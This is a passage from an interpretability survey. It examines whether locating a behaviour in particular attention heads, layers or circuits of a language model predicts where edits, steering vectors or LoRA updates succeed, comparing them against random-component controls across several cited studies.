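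They first repeated an earlier method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts each selected head's output by a fixed vector that points from the average output for false answers towards the average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same procedure at 16 random heads did much worse across 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

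The localized heads beat a random control, but this comparison is not conclusive because the edit and the selection rule both depend on the same activations. Where a probe is inaccurate, the vector calculated from those activations is probably noisy too, so the edit may fail at random heads because it is a poor edit for them.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one LoRA update to make true answers more likely than false ones, and allowed it to write to the output only through the chosen heads. This worked about as well at the 16 localized heads as training it on all the heads. It often worked just as well at the random heads that had failed before.

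They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the update on all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that share holds for the whole model, more than 200 heads would each match the full update on their own.

The single-head result probably overstates how interchangeable the heads are. Only the part of the update that writes to the output is confined to the chosen head. The part that sets the update's strength reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at one head can use information from the whole layer. The other 19 heads also did worse, so the choice of head still mattered at this budget, even though probe accuracy didn't identify the good ones.

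Suppose an optimized edit succeeds 95% of the time at the true location and 90% of the time elsewhere. A success then multiplies the odds that the edited location is the true one by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a 50% probability to only 51%. If edits elsewhere succeeded 10% of the time, the same success would raise it to 90%. Random controls measure the success rate elsewhere, so without them we can't tell how informative a successful edit is.

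For this reason, one example can't support Wang and Veitch's general conclusion that edits by themselves cannot provide evidence for localization. Optimized edits at random places may fail on some other behaviour. But their narrower point holds. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is "localized" to a location that is no better than a random one, and a successful edit alone doesn't show that the location is better than random.

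### How an unused part can change the output

In the two-path model, path B contributes nothing until training changes it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention on activations can use such a dormant path without changing the weights.

Their smallest example turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the middle value plus the last one, which gives x. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The middle value could change the output but is always zero. If we patch from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch makes the network behave as if its input were 3, although the third value, which normally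 determines the output, hasn't changed.

In GPT-2 Small, the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to the indirect-object task. Patching all of its inner activations changed the model's preference between the two names by −8%, slightly the wrong way. Patching along one direction, which Makelov and colleagues had trained to have a large effect, changed it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that doesn't reach the block's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They could find such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

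They also showed that ROME's rank-one fact edits closely resemble interventions of this kind in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL. This could explain why edits succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little, since a rank-one edit can create a new route to the answer whether or not the layer stores the fact. This isn't a problem for editing, but it means that an edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

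Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the combined direction in their small example looks like the genuine one in different coordinates for the hidden values. The dispute is about which directions count as representations. Either way, an optimized change can have a large effect in a component whose ordinary activity has almost no effect.

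### Why a tie doesn't refute an ablation

A tie means that a successful edit is not evidence for the location, but any other evidence for the location remains. Wang and Veitch tested heads chosen with probes, which show that information can be read at a place but not that the model uses it there. Nur'aini and colleagues tested a circuit with stronger support, because removing its heads hurt accuracy far more than removing random heads. Training those heads was still hardly better than training other heads, as in the two-path model. That training result gives no reason to doubt the ablation.

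A localization can be correct even if an edit at that site fails. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines why language models make sign errors in mathematics. In the models it studies, several layers write the sign along a shared direction, so when an intervention misses some of these layers, the others compensate. The paper concludes that editing at a site tests both whether the localization is right and whether the rest of the network preserves the edit's effect.

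Researchers therefore have to measure directly whether a location in the model responds to training or steering. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast which interventions on a model's activations would have a selective effect. The most useful predictor was the measured response to a weak version of the intervention. Localization scores from the unmodified model added little to the forecasts.

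Ablation has weaknesses of its own, including the backup heads mentioned earlier. Another is that the size of the damage depends partly on the method of removal. Shi and colleagues found that, for two circuits in GPT-2 Small, replacing the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the activations of the whole model. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. A localization is therefore more reliable if it holds up under more than one method.

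### Evidence that location matters for the present computation

A tie in training doesn't imply that mechanisms are spread evenly through the model, because random parts generally do much worse when researchers test which parts the model is using. Shi and colleagues compared those two circuits with random ones that could contain up to 90% of the model's connections, and the published circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better.

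*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains models to perform a behaviour using a smaller circuit. Each round ranks the connections between components by their estimated causal effect and cuts the weakest by replacing the activations they carry with those from a prompt that has a different answer. A LoRA adapter then learns to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. The method accepts a cut only if task accuracy stays within 5 points of its starting level and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%.

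Across four tasks and eight models, replacing the causal ranking with a random order produced circuits a median of 50 times larger. This result partly reflects what training can achieve, because the adapter changes the model. In a more direct comparison, using unmodified models without training, random ordering gave circuits 103 times as large as the condensed ones on average, while a gradient-based causal ranking gave circuits 8.1 times as large. Random ordering therefore needed about 13 times as many connections as the causal ranking.

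Senthil Kumar also removed the condensed circuit from the adapted model and left everything else in place. The table shows median accuracy. Guessing would give 0.50 on the indirect-object task.

| Task | Intact | Circuit cut | Equally many random connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
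| Code documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The contrast is probably sharper than in the original models, because training had concentrated each behaviour in its circuit. But the adapter did not create the circuits arbitrarily. Larger circuits found in the original models contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuits' connections, compared with 8% for random sets the size of those larger circuits.

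In a control similar to the layer-matched subsets described earlier, Senthil Kumar replaced each head that fed the final output with another head from the same layer. Median accuracy fell by 62 points, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance.

A random choice can work for an update but fail for a circuit, because the connections left out of a circuit carry the wrong information, unlike weights frozen during an update. In another control, the adapter was trained to work through a random set of connections as large as the condensed circuit, and it never came close to that circuit's accuracy in the 32 combinations of task and model. Failure was almost inevitable for the smallest circuits, since a dozen random connections will rarely link the input to the output. But random sets did poorly even above 200 connections, with a median accuracy of 0.479, against 0.969 for the condensed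 circuits.

#### A tie that depends on the measure

The choice of measure can also produce a tie. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed whole layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. This model has 6 layers with ordinary attention and 18 with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation on long texts. The random controls removed the same number of layers. The intact model averages 0.476 on five benchmarks and has a perplexity of 7.6.

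| Layers removed | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, random | Perplexity, targeted | Perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with ordinary attention | 0.210 | 0.206 | 625 | 41,154 |
| 18 with linear attention | 0.202 | 0.199 | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |

Mean accuracy is nearly the same after targeted and random removal, but this is weak evidence about location because accuracy had little room to fall. Every version of the model scores close to chance on the multiple-choice tests and fails almost completely at arithmetic. Perplexity isn't limited in this way, and it differs between the conditions by factors of 66 and 6.5.

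Random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the result doesn't show that either type of layer is especially important. When six layers were removed, the difference came from one of the five random draws, which included the model's first layer and reached a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, lower than targeted removal. The experiment thus gives strong evidence that the first layer matters, but weak evidence about the type of attention.

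A second model in the same study, Falcon-H1-0.5B, gives a clearer comparison. Each of its blocks contains an attention path and a state-space path, another substitute for attention. Borobia and colleagues removed the state-space paths from one third of the blocks at a time. Removing them from the first third lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, while removing them from the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. They removed the same number of paths each time, so the difference comes from where the paths were.

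### What a win shows

A win over random subsets may reveal as little about the mechanism as a tie does. If v in the two-path model is 3 on the target prompts instead of 1, the gradient for b is 6 while the gradient for a is still 2, so a small step on path B lowers the loss nine times as fast. With a fixed learning rate and limited training, path B wins, although it contributes nothing to the original output. Gradient-based selection would also choose path B, and the resulting tie would show why path B did well.

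If a localized subset beats random subsets but ties with magnitude or gradient selection, the localization is a useful heuristic, but the result doesn't support a causal account. Ha Xuan and colleagues got roughly this result with causal selection on their main extraction task.

Beating all the controls is stronger evidence, but only for the kind of update and the measure tested. Guo and colleagues' lookup edits beat edits to random MLP blocks on multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage after retraining, so the two tests support different conclusions about the same components.

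*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction for steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output, for example to make it more polite. The experiment establishes that the vector controls the output, but not that the model represents politeness with that vector. The vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

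Beating a control by a large margin doesn't settle whether an intervention has found the model's mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared two ways of patching activations at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region in six small models. One copied the whole activation vector from another prompt, and the other copied only its component along a single direction trained to produce that prompt's answer. Although this component is only part of the vector, patching it had a significantly larger effect in 16,489 cases. In one film review, patching the whole vector at a verb moved the model's judgement 9% of the way to the other prompt's, while patching the learned direction moved it 86%.

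Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 cases in which the learned direction changed the output although patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched a second region in the same layer. Most of these changes were small. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole vector, so it had come largely from the original training objective, which rewarded a larger effect. Updates to a subset of weights are optimized in the same way, so a large gain may reflect how far training can push those weights rather than how much the model relied on them before.

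*Does Localization Inform Editing?* notes that even a clear win at one location doesn't show that editing works better where the localization is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that it is the best one available. Researchers can test the link between localization and editing by comparing many components or facts. If a causal account explains the win, training should tend to help most in the components whose removal does the most damage. Causal tracing failed a similar test for fact editing.
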